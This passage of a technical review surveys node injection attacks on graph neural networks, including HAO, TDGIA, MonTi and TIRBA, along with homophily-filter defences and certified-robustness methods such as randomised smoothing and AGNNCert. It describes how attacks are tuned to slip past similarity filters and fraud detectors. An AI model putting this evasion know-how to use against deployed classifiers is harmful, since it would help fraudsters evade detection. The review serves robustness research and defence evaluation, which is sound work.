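A filter also removes genuine edges. On Cora without an attack, GNNGuard was 83.58% accurate and EGuard 84.45%, compared with 84.99% for a GCN. RGAT reached 85.75%, but its layer normalisation may account for some of that. The next table gives a fairer comparison of accuracy without an attack, because both models have the same layer normalisation and adversarial training.

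| Graph | Average homophily | GCN | EGuard | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.90 | 75.67% | 75.44% | 0.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.86 | 71.40% | 69.50% | 1.9 |
| Cora | 0.59 | 86.37% | 83.48% | 2.9 |
| Aminer, 800 chosen targets | 0.38 | 64.41% | 58.06% | 6.4 |
| Computers | 0.31 | 93.22% | 91.04% | 2.2 |

The cost is smallest where neighbours have the most similar features, though Computers loses less than its low homophily would suggest.

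### The three attacks against a filter

Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the best homophily defender in each test on Cora. It was 85.74% without an attack, 83.08% under PGD, 83.61% under MetaGIA and 83.44% under TDGIA. These figures suggest a loss of about two points, but they come from different models.

| Defender on Cora | No attack | PGD | MetaGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.61% | 83.08% | 83.61% | 83.44% |
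| RGAT | 85.74% | 79.28% | 77.97% | 81.79% |

GNNGuard's own loss was at most about half a point. RGAT started out more accurate but lost four to eight points.

Against GNNGuard, the attacker's choice of edges hardly matters, because the model ignores nearly all of them wherever they attach. For the same reason, a larger budget doesn't help the attack much, which fits GNNGuard's nearly flat accuracy in the budget tests by Song and colleagues.

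The filters don't work this well on every graph. On Computers, the best homophily defender fell from 93.17% to 84.91% under both PGD and MetaGIA, barely above the 84.14% of a network that ignores edges. This is likely because genuine neighbours are less alike there, so a threshold low enough to keep their edges also keeps some injected ones.

Filtering can still work where neighbours usually have different labels. On Chameleon, the graph of linked Wikipedia pages, the best homophily defender was 61.89% accurate with or without PGD. Only 26% of its links join pages with the same label, but the average feature homophily is 0.62, slightly higher than on Cora.

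### HAO: an attack that keeps its nodes similar

Chen and colleagues then changed the attack. Their Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) rewards the attacker for keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours:

$$\min\ L_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_I}\sum_{w\ \text{injected}} h_w.$$

The first term is the usual attack loss, $N_I$ is the number of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on similarity. Since $h_w$ changes smoothly with the features, the attacker can optimise both terms together by gradient descent. A strict rule that deleted every dissimilar edge would be useless, because ordinary optimisation makes all the injected edges dissimilar and the rule would delete them all.

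In the example, features of (0.4, 1) would meet both aims. The fake paper's similarity to the target is 0.14, which passes a threshold of 0.1, and it contributes −0.2 to the biology score. This is still harmful, but a fake paper at (−1, 1) would do 15 times as much harm to an undefended model. With 302 features, as on Cora, the attacker has far more combinations to choose from.

HAO measures a fake paper's similarity to its neighbours as a group. A fake paper that cites 20 targets from different subjects can resemble their average while differing from some of them, so a filter that tests each edge may still remove some of its citations.

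The attacker doesn't need to have access to the defender's model or know its threshold. Chen and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8 and chose ones that didn't weaken the attack on the surrogate.

Their Theorem 3 states that, under the conditions of Theorem 2, an attack with HAO changes the graph's homophily no more than one without it, and therefore does at least as much damage to a homophily defender. As stated, the theorem covers any $\lambda$ above zero, which can't be right. With a very large $\lambda$, the fake paper would become nearly a copy of its target, so it would pass the filter and strengthen the correct label. Without HAO, the filter would remove the fake paper, with no effect on the target. The theorem is plausible for moderate $\lambda$, but the evidence that HAO works comes from the experiments.

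### Accuracy with HAO

With HAO, RGAT was the best homophily defender against all three attacks, but its accuracy on Cora fell to 52.60% under PGD, 49.25% under MetaGIA and 56.95% under TDGIA, all below the 61.75% of a network that uses only features. GNNGuard, which had lost almost no accuracy without HAO, fell to 44.02%, 45.41% and 50.79%, respectively.

In the next table, each cell gives the best homophily defender's accuracy without HAO and then with it.

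| Graph, all test nodes | Features only | PGD | MetaGIA | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 61.75% | 83.08% → 52.60% | 83.61% → 49.25% | 83.44% → 56.95% |
| Citeseer | 65.55% | 74.70% → 69.05% | 74.70% → 68.04% | 74.76% → 60.91% |
| Computers | 84.14% | 84.91% → 79.33% | 84.91% → 78.96% | 88.32% → 74.77% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 52.49% | 68.18% → 55.38% | 68.47% → 57.05% | 64.49% → 49.36% |

On Cora and Computers, a defender would have done better to ignore the graph under any of the three attacks. On Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv, this was true only under TDGIA. With HAO, TDGIA was the weakest of the three attacks on Cora and the strongest on the other graphs, so the attacks don't rank consistently against a filter either.

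The results also depend heavily on which filter the defender uses. On Citeseer, PGD with HAO lowered GNNGuard's accuracy to 33.83%, but RGAT's was 69.05%, almost the same as under PGD without HAO. RGAT had a higher threshold than GNNGuard there (0.2 instead of 0.1), and it also compares original features and uses layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues didn't test these differences separately.

### ATDGIA: choosing targets for HAO

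ATDGIA, the TDGIA variant that skips targets whose labels have already flipped, suits HAO because attacking those targets again would lower their homophily for no gain. Its score for a target $v$ is

$$s_v = (1-p_v)\,I_v\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d\,\deg(v)}} + \frac{0.1}{\deg(v)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the degree budget and $p_v$ is the same probability as in TDGIA's score. The factor $I_v$ is 1 while the surrogate still predicts the original label and 0 afterwards.

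The factor $1-p_v$ can outweigh the number of links, while TDGIA's confidence factor can do so only when the papers have similar numbers of links. With 20 links per fake paper, a four-link paper at 55% confidence scores 0.057 and a single-link paper at 99% scores 0.003, but TDGIA would attack the single-link paper first.

On Cora, ATDGIA with HAO lowered the best homophily defender's accuracy to 42.18%, further than any of the three main attacks did. ATDGIA without HAO left the best defender at 83.07%, so better target selection alone didn't overcome the filter.

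### The cost to the attacker

HAO makes attacks weaker against models that don't filter edges, because it stops the attacker from using the most harmful features. Chen and colleagues show this for a plain GCN, where attacks do less damage as $\lambda$ increases.

For the 18 least robust models on Cora, none of which filters edges, the same subtraction as before gives these averages.

| Attack on Cora | Average accuracy without HAO | With HAO |
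|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| MetaGIA | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| TDGIA | 53.5% | 59.0% |

HAO weakens PGD the least and MetaGIA the most. Some models with other kinds of protection are also more accurate when the attack uses HAO. For example, RobustGCN was 63.53% accurate under MetaGIA without HAO and 69.83% accurate with it.

Averaged over all 38 models, HAO still made the three attacks stronger on each of the main graphs, because the 12 models that filter edges lost more accuracy in total than the other 26 gained. That average depends on the mix of models. On Chameleon, HAO made PGD weaker overall, raising average accuracy from 33.24% to 38.00%.

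An attacker who doesn't know whether the defender uses a filter therefore has to decide whether to add HAO. On Cora, adding it to PGD would make the attack slightly weaker without a filter and much stronger with one.

### Layer normalisation and FLAG

Defenders can combine a filter with other defences. Chen and colleagues used layer normalisation, either on the features before the first layer or between layers, and a form of adversarial training called FLAG.

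*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (2020) introduced FLAG to make GNNs generalise better, not specifically as a defence. During training, FLAG repeatedly uses gradients to find small, harmful changes to the nodes' features and trains the model on the changed features. It does not change the edges, as *Benchmarking Toxic Molecule Classification using Graph Neural Networks and Few Shot Learning* (2023) points out. Training with FLAG therefore includes altered features but no injected nodes, unlike the adversarial training in GRB.

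The table shows the effect of these additions on GNNGuard. The two rows with FLAG use EGuard, because GNNGuard was too slow for adversarial training.

| Added to the filter, on Cora | No attack | PGD | PGD with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.61% | 83.08% | 44.02% |
| FLAG | 85.56% | 85.35% | 53.99% |
| Normalisation between layers | 83.18% | 83.11% | 53.68% |
| Normalisation before the first layer | 81.72% | 81.44% | 68.12% |
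| Both kinds of normalisation | 79.56% | 79.74% | 74.21% |
| Both kinds and FLAG | 83.48% | 82.53% | 77.99% |

Under ordinary PGD, the additions seem to do little, and some lower accuracy. With HAO, they change accuracy by up to 34 points. Normalising the original features helps most among the single additions, probably because it reduces the influence of extreme values. An injected node can then no longer use larger feature values to make up for a less harmful direction.

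Chen and colleagues label the most heavily protected models "Combo", meaning either robust models with at least one addition or plain models with at least two. On Cora, the best Combo model was about 86% accurate under each of the three attacks without HAO. With HAO, the best accuracy was 77.99% under PGD, 76.80% under MetaGIA and 79.45% under TDGIA, all well above the features-only network's accuracy.

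The best Combo model under PGD with HAO was EGuard with all three additions. Under MetaGIA it was RobustGCN with FLAG, and under TDGIA it was a GCN with FLAG and both kinds of normalisation. Neither of the last two models filters edges, so filtering isn't essential for resisting HAO. The figures for the best models are slightly optimistic, because a defender has to choose one model before knowing the attack.

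Even the Combo models can fail when the attacker concentrates on fewer targets. On ogbn-arxiv, with 800 targets and 15 injected links for each, the best Combo model was about 71% accurate under each of the three attacks without HAO. With HAO, the best one was 69.38% accurate under PGD, but only 48.06% under MetaGIA and 42.53% under TDGIA. PGD, which places edges at random, was therefore by far the weakest attack with HAO in this test, although it was about as effective as the others without it.

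### What a fair test of a defence requires

With the same model, graph and budget, GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora was 83.44% under ordinary TDGIA and 50.79% in the other TDGIA test. The higher figure mainly shows that ordinary TDGIA wasn't designed to get past a filter. Chen and colleagues conclude that simple homophily defenders aren't really robust, and that they looked robust because earlier injection attacks relied on edges between dissimilar nodes, which are easy to block.

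This problem also affects defences against other graph attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none of the papers had tested their defence with an attack adapted to it. They then designed such attacks for seven popular defences, including GNNGuard. Most of the seven were at best slightly more robust than an undefended GCN, and some were less robust.

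Their attacks changed existing edges, so the results don't measure robustness to injection. But their explanation fits HAO well. Many defences rely on a property that separates harmful edges from genuine ones, often chosen after studying a single attack. The attacker can respond by using only edges that pass the test or, as HAO does, by adding the defence's criterion to the attack loss.

HAO is still a fairly mild test by the standards of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who give the attacker full knowledge of the model and its defences and replace any part of the defence that blocks useful gradients. An attacker using HAO has a plain GCN as a surrogate and knows only that the filter probably relies on similarity. An attacker who optimised directly against GNNGuard could probably lower its accuracy further, so the figures with HAO are an upper limit on robustness.

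Results from attacks that aren't adapted to the defence still have some value, because a real attacker may not know how it works, but they only measure robustness to that kind of attacker. A defender needs to test attacks both with and without HAO, since each version is stronger against some models.

### Newer defences

Similarity filters remain common. *TopFeaRe* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) scores pairs of nodes by combining the cosine similarity of their features (weight 0.7) with the overlap between their neighbourhoods within two links (weight 0.3). It removes the lowest-scoring edges one at a time, and restores an edge if removing it lowers the paper's measure of connection strength for the two nodes it joined.

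The method worked well in Fan and colleagues' tests. On Cora-ML, with Metattack changing 25% of the links, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 56.65% to 79.20%. But they tested it only against Metattack, Nettack, DICE, and Xu and colleagues' topology attack, all of which modify the existing graph. They mention node injection as a threat but didn't test it. HAO would probably raise an injected node's score, because most of the score depends on feature similarity.

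Defences may also protect some nodes much less than others. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that defended models, like ordinary GNNs, are less accurate on nodes with few edges. TDGIA attacks those nodes first, so a defence's average accuracy may overstate how well it protects them.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes most existing defences as heuristics that work against specific attacks but offer no guarantee against others. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), does provide a guarantee, and its tests include injected nodes. In these tests, the attacker adds nodes with five links each to the training data, so the results apply to poisoning, not to the test-time attacks compared here. One version of PGNNCert guaranteed more correct predictions than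 any of the three earlier methods it was compared with.

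## How large an injection can be guaranteed harmless?

On small citation graphs, researchers can guarantee that many predictions won't change when about 100 nodes with six links each are injected, and a newer method can do this for about 200 nodes with any number of links. But the models with these guarantees classify most papers almost entirely by each paper's own features. A network that ignores links has the same protection against test-time injection, however large the budget.

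### Why surviving an attack is not a guarantee

An attack experiment measures the damage from one attack, whereas a certificate proves that no injection within a stated budget can change a prediction, whatever links and features the attacker chooses. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. Accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

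That gap can be very wide. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured both figures for one of their defended models on Cora-ML. The attack used HAO, and each injected node had up to five links.

| Injected nodes | Accuracy under the attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 42.9% |
| 30 | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| 40 | 77.0% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 2.1% |

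With 50 injected nodes, the worst attack could leave accuracy anywhere from 2.1% to 76.2%. The upper figure is weak evidence of robustness because the attack that produced it was mild, lowering an undefended GCN's accuracy only from 81.6% to 76.4%.

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for homophily defenders (Proposition E.1), but it covers one simplified case, not every injection within a node and degree budget.

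### Randomised smoothing

Lai and colleagues obtain their certificates by randomised smoothing, which turns any GNN into a voting system:

1. Copy the graph and delete each node with probability $p_n$ and each link with probability $p_e$. A deleted node loses all its links.
2. Classify the target node in this thinned copy.
3. Repeat many times (100,000 for test-time attacks) and predict the label with the most votes.

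If a copy cuts off every injected node, the attack doesn't affect that copy's vote. The defender needs this to happen often enough that the remaining votes can't change the winner.

The guarantee can shrink quickly as more nodes are injected. In a simplified calculation where each node is deleted with probability 0.9, the probability that all the injected nodes disappear from a copy is 0.59 for 5 nodes, 0.35 for 10 and 0.005 for 50. This calculation is more pessimistic than the bound in the paper, because an injected node is also harmless if it survives but loses all its links.

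The full bound includes those cases. For $b$ injected nodes with at most $d$ links each, the probability that a copy cuts off all of them is at least

$$P = \Big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,(p_e + p_n - p_e\,p_n)^{d}\Big)^{b}.$$

The inner bracket is the probability that a link disappears, either directly or because the node at its other end does. Let $s_1$ be the winning label's share of the votes on the clean graph, and $s_2$ the runner-up's. In the worst case, every copy that still contains an active injected node votes for the runner-up. The winner then keeps a share of $P s_1$, and the runner-up has $P s_2 + 1 - P$. The prediction is safe if the first is larger, which gives the condition

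$$P\,(s_1 - s_2 + 1) > 1.$$

Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee requires $P$ to be above one half. The defender can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so Lai and colleagues use a cautious estimate of each share, and the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

The next table gives the largest number of injected nodes for which this condition holds when both deletion probabilities are 0.9.

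| Links per injected node | Unanimous vote | Vote of 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 118 | 100 |
| 20 | 37 | 31 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| No limit | 6 | 5 |

For example, suppose 90% of the copies vote for biology and 10% for physics. With 50 injected nodes of six links each, $P$ is 0.75, so biology keeps at least 67% of the votes and still wins. With 110 such nodes, $P$ is 0.52 and physics could win by 53% to 47%. The certificate then fails, though this doesn't mean that an attack exists.

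### What the guarantee costs

The next table gives certified accuracy against test-time attacks. For each figure, Lai and colleagues report the best result across several deletion settings, so the figures in a row may come from different settings.

| Graph | Links per injected node | No injection | 3 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Cora-ML | 10 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
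| Citeseer | 5 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Without an attack, an ordinary GCN was 81.6% accurate on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer, so smoothing lowers accuracy by about eight points on Cora-ML and three on Citeseer. A features-only network, which ignores the graph, was 69.1% accurate on Cora-ML and 66.0% on Citeseer. At 10 injected nodes, the smoothed model's guaranteed accuracy is therefore at most four points higher than the features-only network's on Cora-ML, and less than one point higher on Citeseer.

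The guarantee barely shrinks in this table because the smoothed model hardly uses links. The deletion step applies to the target too, and the paper's proof treats a deleted node as one that stays in the graph without links. If $p_n$ is 0.9, the target has no neighbours in at least 90% of the copies. In those copies, a GCN with fixed weights uses only the target's own features and gives the same answer each time, so that answer always wins the vote.

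By this argument, no test-time injection could change the prediction, however large it was. The limit of 118 nodes comes from the proof, which covers any classifier and so can't rely on this property. The model's lead over the features-only network must come from training, since links don't affect which label the model predicts at test time.

Lai and colleagues' best variant against poisoning attacks avoids this problem by discarding votes from copies in which the target has no links. The table at the start of this section gives results for this variant, with $p_n$ at 0.9 and $p_e$ at 0.1. Without an attack, the variant was 78.4% accurate, only about three points below a GCN, but its certified accuracy fell to 53.3% at 10 injected nodes and almost to zero at 50.

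Part of that fall may come from the small number of votes. Certifying against poisoning requires training a new model on every copy, so Lai and colleagues used only 1,000 copies, and more copies improved the results. The certificate assumes that the attacker at most doubles any existing node's number of links, so it doesn't cover an attack that attaches several fake papers to a paper with one link, as TDGIA might.

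### One attack for all targets

The certificates above treat each target separately, as if the attacker could spend the whole budget on each. A real attacker has to attack all targets with the same injected nodes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint to prove that many predictions in a group will stay unchanged, even if the attacker can choose which ones to target.

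They assume that a single message from an injected node is enough to change a copy's vote. If an attack on a two-layer GNN creates $n_1$ direct links and $n_2$ two-link paths from injected nodes to a target, the target is safe when

$$1 - p_1^{\,n_1}\,p_2^{\,n_2} < \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}, \qquad p_i = 1 - \big((1-p_e)(1-p_n)\big)^i.$$

The left side is an upper bound on the probability that at least one message gets through. With both deletion probabilities at 0.9, $p_1$ is 0.99, and breaking the guarantee for a target with a unanimous vote takes 69 direct links. An attacker who injects 100 nodes with six links each has 600 links, which is enough for only eight such targets if two-link paths are ignored.

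Computing the certificate means finding the largest number of targets that any allowed attack could put at risk. Solving this exactly is too slow, so Lai and colleagues let the attacker use fractions of links. This gives the attacker more options than a real one has, so the guarantee is still valid. The calculation takes about a minute for 140 injected nodes.

The table gives the share of 100 random targets with a guarantee. Injected nodes may have six links on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer, about the average in each graph.

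| Graph and certificate | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | 120 nodes | 140 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, one target at a time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML, collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer, one target at a time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer, collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

For votes between 90% and 100%, the earlier condition predicts the sudden drop on Cora-ML between 100 and 120 nodes. Collective certificates decline more gradually. They are slightly weaker at small budgets because of the fractional links, but a defender can calculate both kinds and use the better one.

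All 100 targets were papers that the model already classified correctly, so these percentages are not certified accuracies. If the model was about 72% accurate, as in the earlier tests with heavy deletion, a guarantee for 86.2% of its correct predictions would cover about 62% of all papers. That is less than the 69.1% that the features-only network could guarantee.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

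*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces random deletion with a fixed division of the graph, so its guarantee doesn't depend on sampling. The method treats each link as two one-way links and uses a hash function to assign all of a node's outgoing links to one of many subgraphs. The GNN classifies the target in every subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

An injected node can send messages in only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote, however many links it has. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, reducing the lead by up to two. The prediction is safe if the number of injected nodes is at most half the winner's lead, or less than half if a tie would go to the runner-up. With 430 votes for biology and 20 for physics, the prediction can withstand 205 injected nodes if a tie goes to biology.

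A second version divides the links themselves among the subgraphs. An injected node with 20 links can then change up to 20 votes, so the limit applies to the total number of injected links.

Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% at a budget of 200 for both versions. In the first version, the budget is 200 injected nodes of any degree, far more than randomised smoothing could cover. They also ran the method on a product graph with 2 million nodes.

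But this method also makes little use of the graph. A guarantee against 200 injected nodes needs a lead of about 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with four links receives messages from its neighbours in at most four of these subgraphs. In the rest, the GNN classifies it by its features alone. For papers like this, the vote is again almost the same as the prediction of a features-only model.

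PGNNCert, the related method for resisting poisoning attacks, trains a separate classifier on each subgraph. According to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, it can withstand up to 25 injected nodes of any degree with its default of 50 subgraphs. Compared with a normally trained GCN, clean accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 85% on Pubmed, and rose from 66% to 67% on Citeseer. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't give injected nodes false training labels, so it doesn't cover attacks such as NIPA.

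Other recent work doesn't cover injection. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to recover the accuracy lost to smoothing by rewiring the thinned graphs and counting only confident votes, but their guarantees cover only changes to links between existing nodes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives guarantees against false labels and altered links in the training data.

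### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Most attack experiments use larger budgets than randomised smoothing can certify for a single target. The last column below applies the condition from *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* with both deletion probabilities at 0.9 and a unanimous vote, which is the best case for the defender.

| Attack experiment | Injected nodes | Links per node | Most nodes the certificate allows |
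|---|---|---|---|
| GRB's sample code, Cora | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Chen and colleagues, Cora | 60 | 20 | 37 |
| Chen and colleagues, Citeseer | 90 | 10 | 72 |
| Zou and colleagues, ogbn-arxiv | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, ogbn-arxiv | 1,500 | 100 | 10 |

Only the budget in GRB's sample code is within the limit. The collective certificate has no such sharp limit, but its published tests allow only four or six links per injected node. AGNNCert's budget of 200 nodes would cover the attacks on Cora and Citeseer but not those on ogbn-arxiv.

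## Can an attacker do as much with a smaller or more realistic budget?

An attacker can often change the label of one chosen node with a single fake node and a single link, but lowering accuracy across a whole graph still takes far more of both. Since 2024, researchers have designed attacks that drop one or two of the assumptions behind the usual budgets, but none of the attacks below drops them all.

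### What the usual budgets assume

The fake nodes in most tests have many more links than real nodes. Chen and colleagues gave each fake paper in Cora 20 links, while the average real paper has fewer than four. In ogbn-arxiv, they allowed each fake paper 100 links, while the average real paper has about 14. A real paper can have 100 references, but 1,500 such papers added at once would be easy to notice.

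The attacker can also choose any feature values within the allowed range, although a real paper's features come from its text, and there may be no text that would produce the chosen values. Finally, the attacker knows the whole graph and most of its labels, and uses them to train a surrogate model.

### Dividing the links unevenly

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) presents MonTi, an attack designed for groups of fraudsters. The group already has fraudulent nodes in the graph, such as fake news articles, and injects new nodes around them so that a fraud detector labels the original nodes benign.

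TDGIA gives every fake node the same number of links and adds the nodes in batches. MonTi creates all the fake nodes at once. Its transformer takes in the targets, up to 128 nodes near them and the fake nodes, then produces the fake nodes' features and a score for every possible link. Each fake node gets one link to a target, and the remaining links go to the highest-scoring pairs, including pairs of fake nodes. With three fake nodes and nine links, one node could have seven links and the others one each.

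The injected nodes have fewer links than the original ones. On GossipCop-S, a graph that links news articles tweeted by the same people, an injected article has about 45 links, while the average original article has 469. But the total budget is not small, averaging 52 injected articles and 2,356 links for a group of about 12 targets.

The table shows the percentage of fraudulent targets that two detectors labelled benign. CARE-GNN selects neighbours by similarity, and GAGA groups them by their known labels. YelpChi is a graph of reviews, and LifeIns is a graph of insurance claims. Both attacks used a GCN as the surrogate.

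| Graph | Detector | No attack | TDGIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.02% | 55.17% | 88.40% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.68% | 24.59% | 41.34% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.79% | 30.08% | 55.59% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.00% | 28.23% | 29.63% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.42% | 18.34% | 18.63% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.68% | 23.38% | 27.25% |

Varying the number of links per fake node explains little of MonTi's lead. When Choi and colleagues gave every fake node the same number of links on GossipCop-S, the rate fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Choosing links at random lowered it by 4 to 9 points, and copying features from random real nodes lowered it by 11 to 18. Even with random links, MonTi did far more damage than TDGIA.

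TDGIA's weak results may have more to do with which label it attacks. The published method pushes each target away from the label the surrogate predicts. If the surrogate already labels a fraudulent node benign, TDGIA pushes the node back towards the correct label, whereas MonTi always pushes towards benign. Choi and colleagues also tested TDGIA against a plain GCN, and the results fit this explanation if they kept TDGIA's rule for choosing the label. On YelpChi, the GCN mislabelled 87.14% of the targets before the attack and 86.87% after it. On LifeIns, TDGIA raised the rate from 27.72% to 83.28%. Choi and colleagues attribute the weak results to TDGIA's failure to link fake nodes to one another.

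Choi and colleagues also report MonTi's effect by group size. For groups with at most ten nodes, including direct neighbours, the budget formula allows one fake node, and CARE-GNN's error rate on the targets rose from 48.04% to 58.69%. For groups with more than 1,000 nodes, it rose from 55.00% to 98.70%. They conclude that large groups are more dangerous, but the formula also allowed at least 50 fake nodes for each of those groups, so the larger increase could be due to the group's size, the bigger budget, or both.

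MonTi hardly affects any nodes except its targets. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN's error rate on the other test nodes was 18.72% before the attack and 18.65% after it. Accuracy over all test nodes would barely change, even though the attack hid nearly nine in ten of its targets. A success rate on chosen targets therefore can't be used to measure the fall in overall accuracy, which most of the earlier comparisons of PGD, TDGIA and MetaGIA measured.

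### One fake node with one link

The smallest possible budget is one fake node with one link. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, published in July 2026, tests an attack called TIRBA under this limit. The link has to go to the target, so the attacker chooses only the fake node's features.

TIRBA learns by trial and error from the target model's probabilities, without a surrogate model. For each target node, it pulls the fake node's features towards the average features of the class the model considers second most probable. If the model gives a paper a 70% probability of being biology and 20% of being physics, the fake paper starts to resemble a typical physics paper. The attack's reward is the rise in the model's error. Removing the pull towards the second class weakened the attack more than removing either of its other two main components.

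This is also the only study in this section that tests PGD. The table gives the error rate of a GCN on the targets.

| Graph | No attack | Random node | TDGIA | PGD | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.80% | 23.66% | 28.60% | 47.97% | 63.80% |
| Citeseer | 31.60% | 37.00% | 41.22% | 58.60% | 73.98% |
| Cora-ML | 21.50% | 22.83% | 25.84% | 52.38% | 58.93% |
| Pubmed | 23.70% | 62.80% | 70.00% | 69.22% | 88.76% |

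PGD did more damage than TDGIA in 12 of 16 cases across four graphs and four models. TDGIA's method for choosing links can't help here, so the gap must come from the features. The paper cites both Chen et al. and Xu et al.'s topology attack for PGD, but a budget of one injected node only makes sense for the injection version. None of the studies in this section that compare attacks lists MetaGIA as a baseline.

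TIRBA's feature budget only loosely limits how many features a fake node has, although it is meant to cap them as if they were words. The attack gives every feature a fractional value between 0 and 1 and penalises only the sum of these values. The paper describes no step that turns the fractions into words that are either present or absent.

On Pubmed, a random fake node accounts for most of the damage. Choi and colleagues, in their paper on MonTi, and Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, ran the same kind of test on this graph with different results. The attack in *JANUS* aims to make fake nodes hard to detect. G²A2C is an earlier attack that also learns from queries.

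| Attack on a GCN, Pubmed | Test of MonTi | Test of TIRBA | Test of JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 23.7% | 21.9% |
| Random node | 24.9% | 62.8% | not tested |
| TDGIA | 47.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| G²A2C | 82.0% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| The paper's own attack | 85.3% | 88.8% | 89.5% |

A random node did almost nothing in one test and raised the error rate by 39 points in another, so the papers must have built their random nodes or prepared the data differently. TDGIA's results in the two tests also differ by more than 20 points. A success rate from one paper therefore can't serve as a baseline for another, even when both use the same graph, type of model and budget.

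One node per target is a small budget only if there are few targets. Attacking all 804 test papers in GRB's version of Cora this way would take 804 fake papers, equal to 30% of the graph. Chen and colleagues used 60. They had more links per target (1.5 instead of one), but each fake paper had to mislead about 20 targets with a single set of features. TIRBA has a large advantage because it can design a separate fake paper for each target.

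In tests on Cora and Pubmed, TIRBA's success rate rose steadily with more nodes or more links and then levelled off. MonTi's success rate on GossipCop-S rose sharply at first and then levelled off too.

### Doing without a surrogate

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* introduced QUGIA, which also replaces the surrogate with queries but attacks a whole test set. It keeps the usual limits on nodes, links and feature values. For each fake node, it works as follows:

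1. Pick a target, starting with those that have the most neighbours in the test set.
2. Link the fake node to the target and to some of those neighbours, chosen at random.
3. Copy the target's features, then move a fixed number of them, $K$, to the far end of the feature range.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if it made the attack stronger, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other sets of $K$ features, using past results to estimate which features matter.

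The first step roughly reverses TDGIA's order, which starts with nodes that have few links. The aim is to affect a target and its neighbours together. Neighbours tend to be alike, so a fake node that resembles the target should also resemble them, and the attack can get past a similarity filter without a term like HAO's in its loss.

How well this works depends on $K$. Suppose a target has 100 features, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and features can range from −1 to 1. An exact copy has a similarity of 1 to the target. Moving one of the copy's features to the end of the range with the opposite sign lowers the similarity to 0.63. Moving six lowers it to 0.13, which still passes a threshold of 0.1, but moving seven lowers it to 0.08, and the filter removes the link.

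QUGIA also stops attacking a target once a wrong class leads by 0.05, so it wastes little effort on targets that are already misclassified. Any links left at the end go to the nodes closest to changing class. The paper reports that QUGIA outperformed TDGIA, ATDGIA and AGIA, with and without HAO, across six datasets and six models.

In TIRBA and QUGIA, each query measures the effect of a fake node that is already in the graph, so an attacker on a live system would have to create that node and keep editing it while watching the model's outputs. This is feasible for a social media profile but much less so for a published paper. Both attacks also need the model's scores, but many systems show users only a decision.

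Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, avoid repeated queries. Their attack needs only one, which returns the model's outputs for the existing nodes before any injection. By default, the fake nodes' features are all zero. Such a node can still do harm because it passes messages between the real nodes it connects. In a linear model with two layers, the change in the real nodes' outputs is

$$S_v S_v^{\top} X\Theta,$$

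where $S_v$ holds the weights of the links between real and fake nodes. The product $S_v S_v^{\top}$ describes the two-step paths that run from one real node through a fake node to another. Kohli and Sikdar derive the weights that make this change as large as possible for a given overall size of $S_v$.

Those weights can be fractions, and the best solution generally spreads them over many real nodes, so limiting their overall size is not equivalent to setting a degree budget. A large change in the outputs also doesn't guarantee wrong labels, because the method doesn't control which nodes' outputs change or in what direction.

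### Fake nodes that need real text

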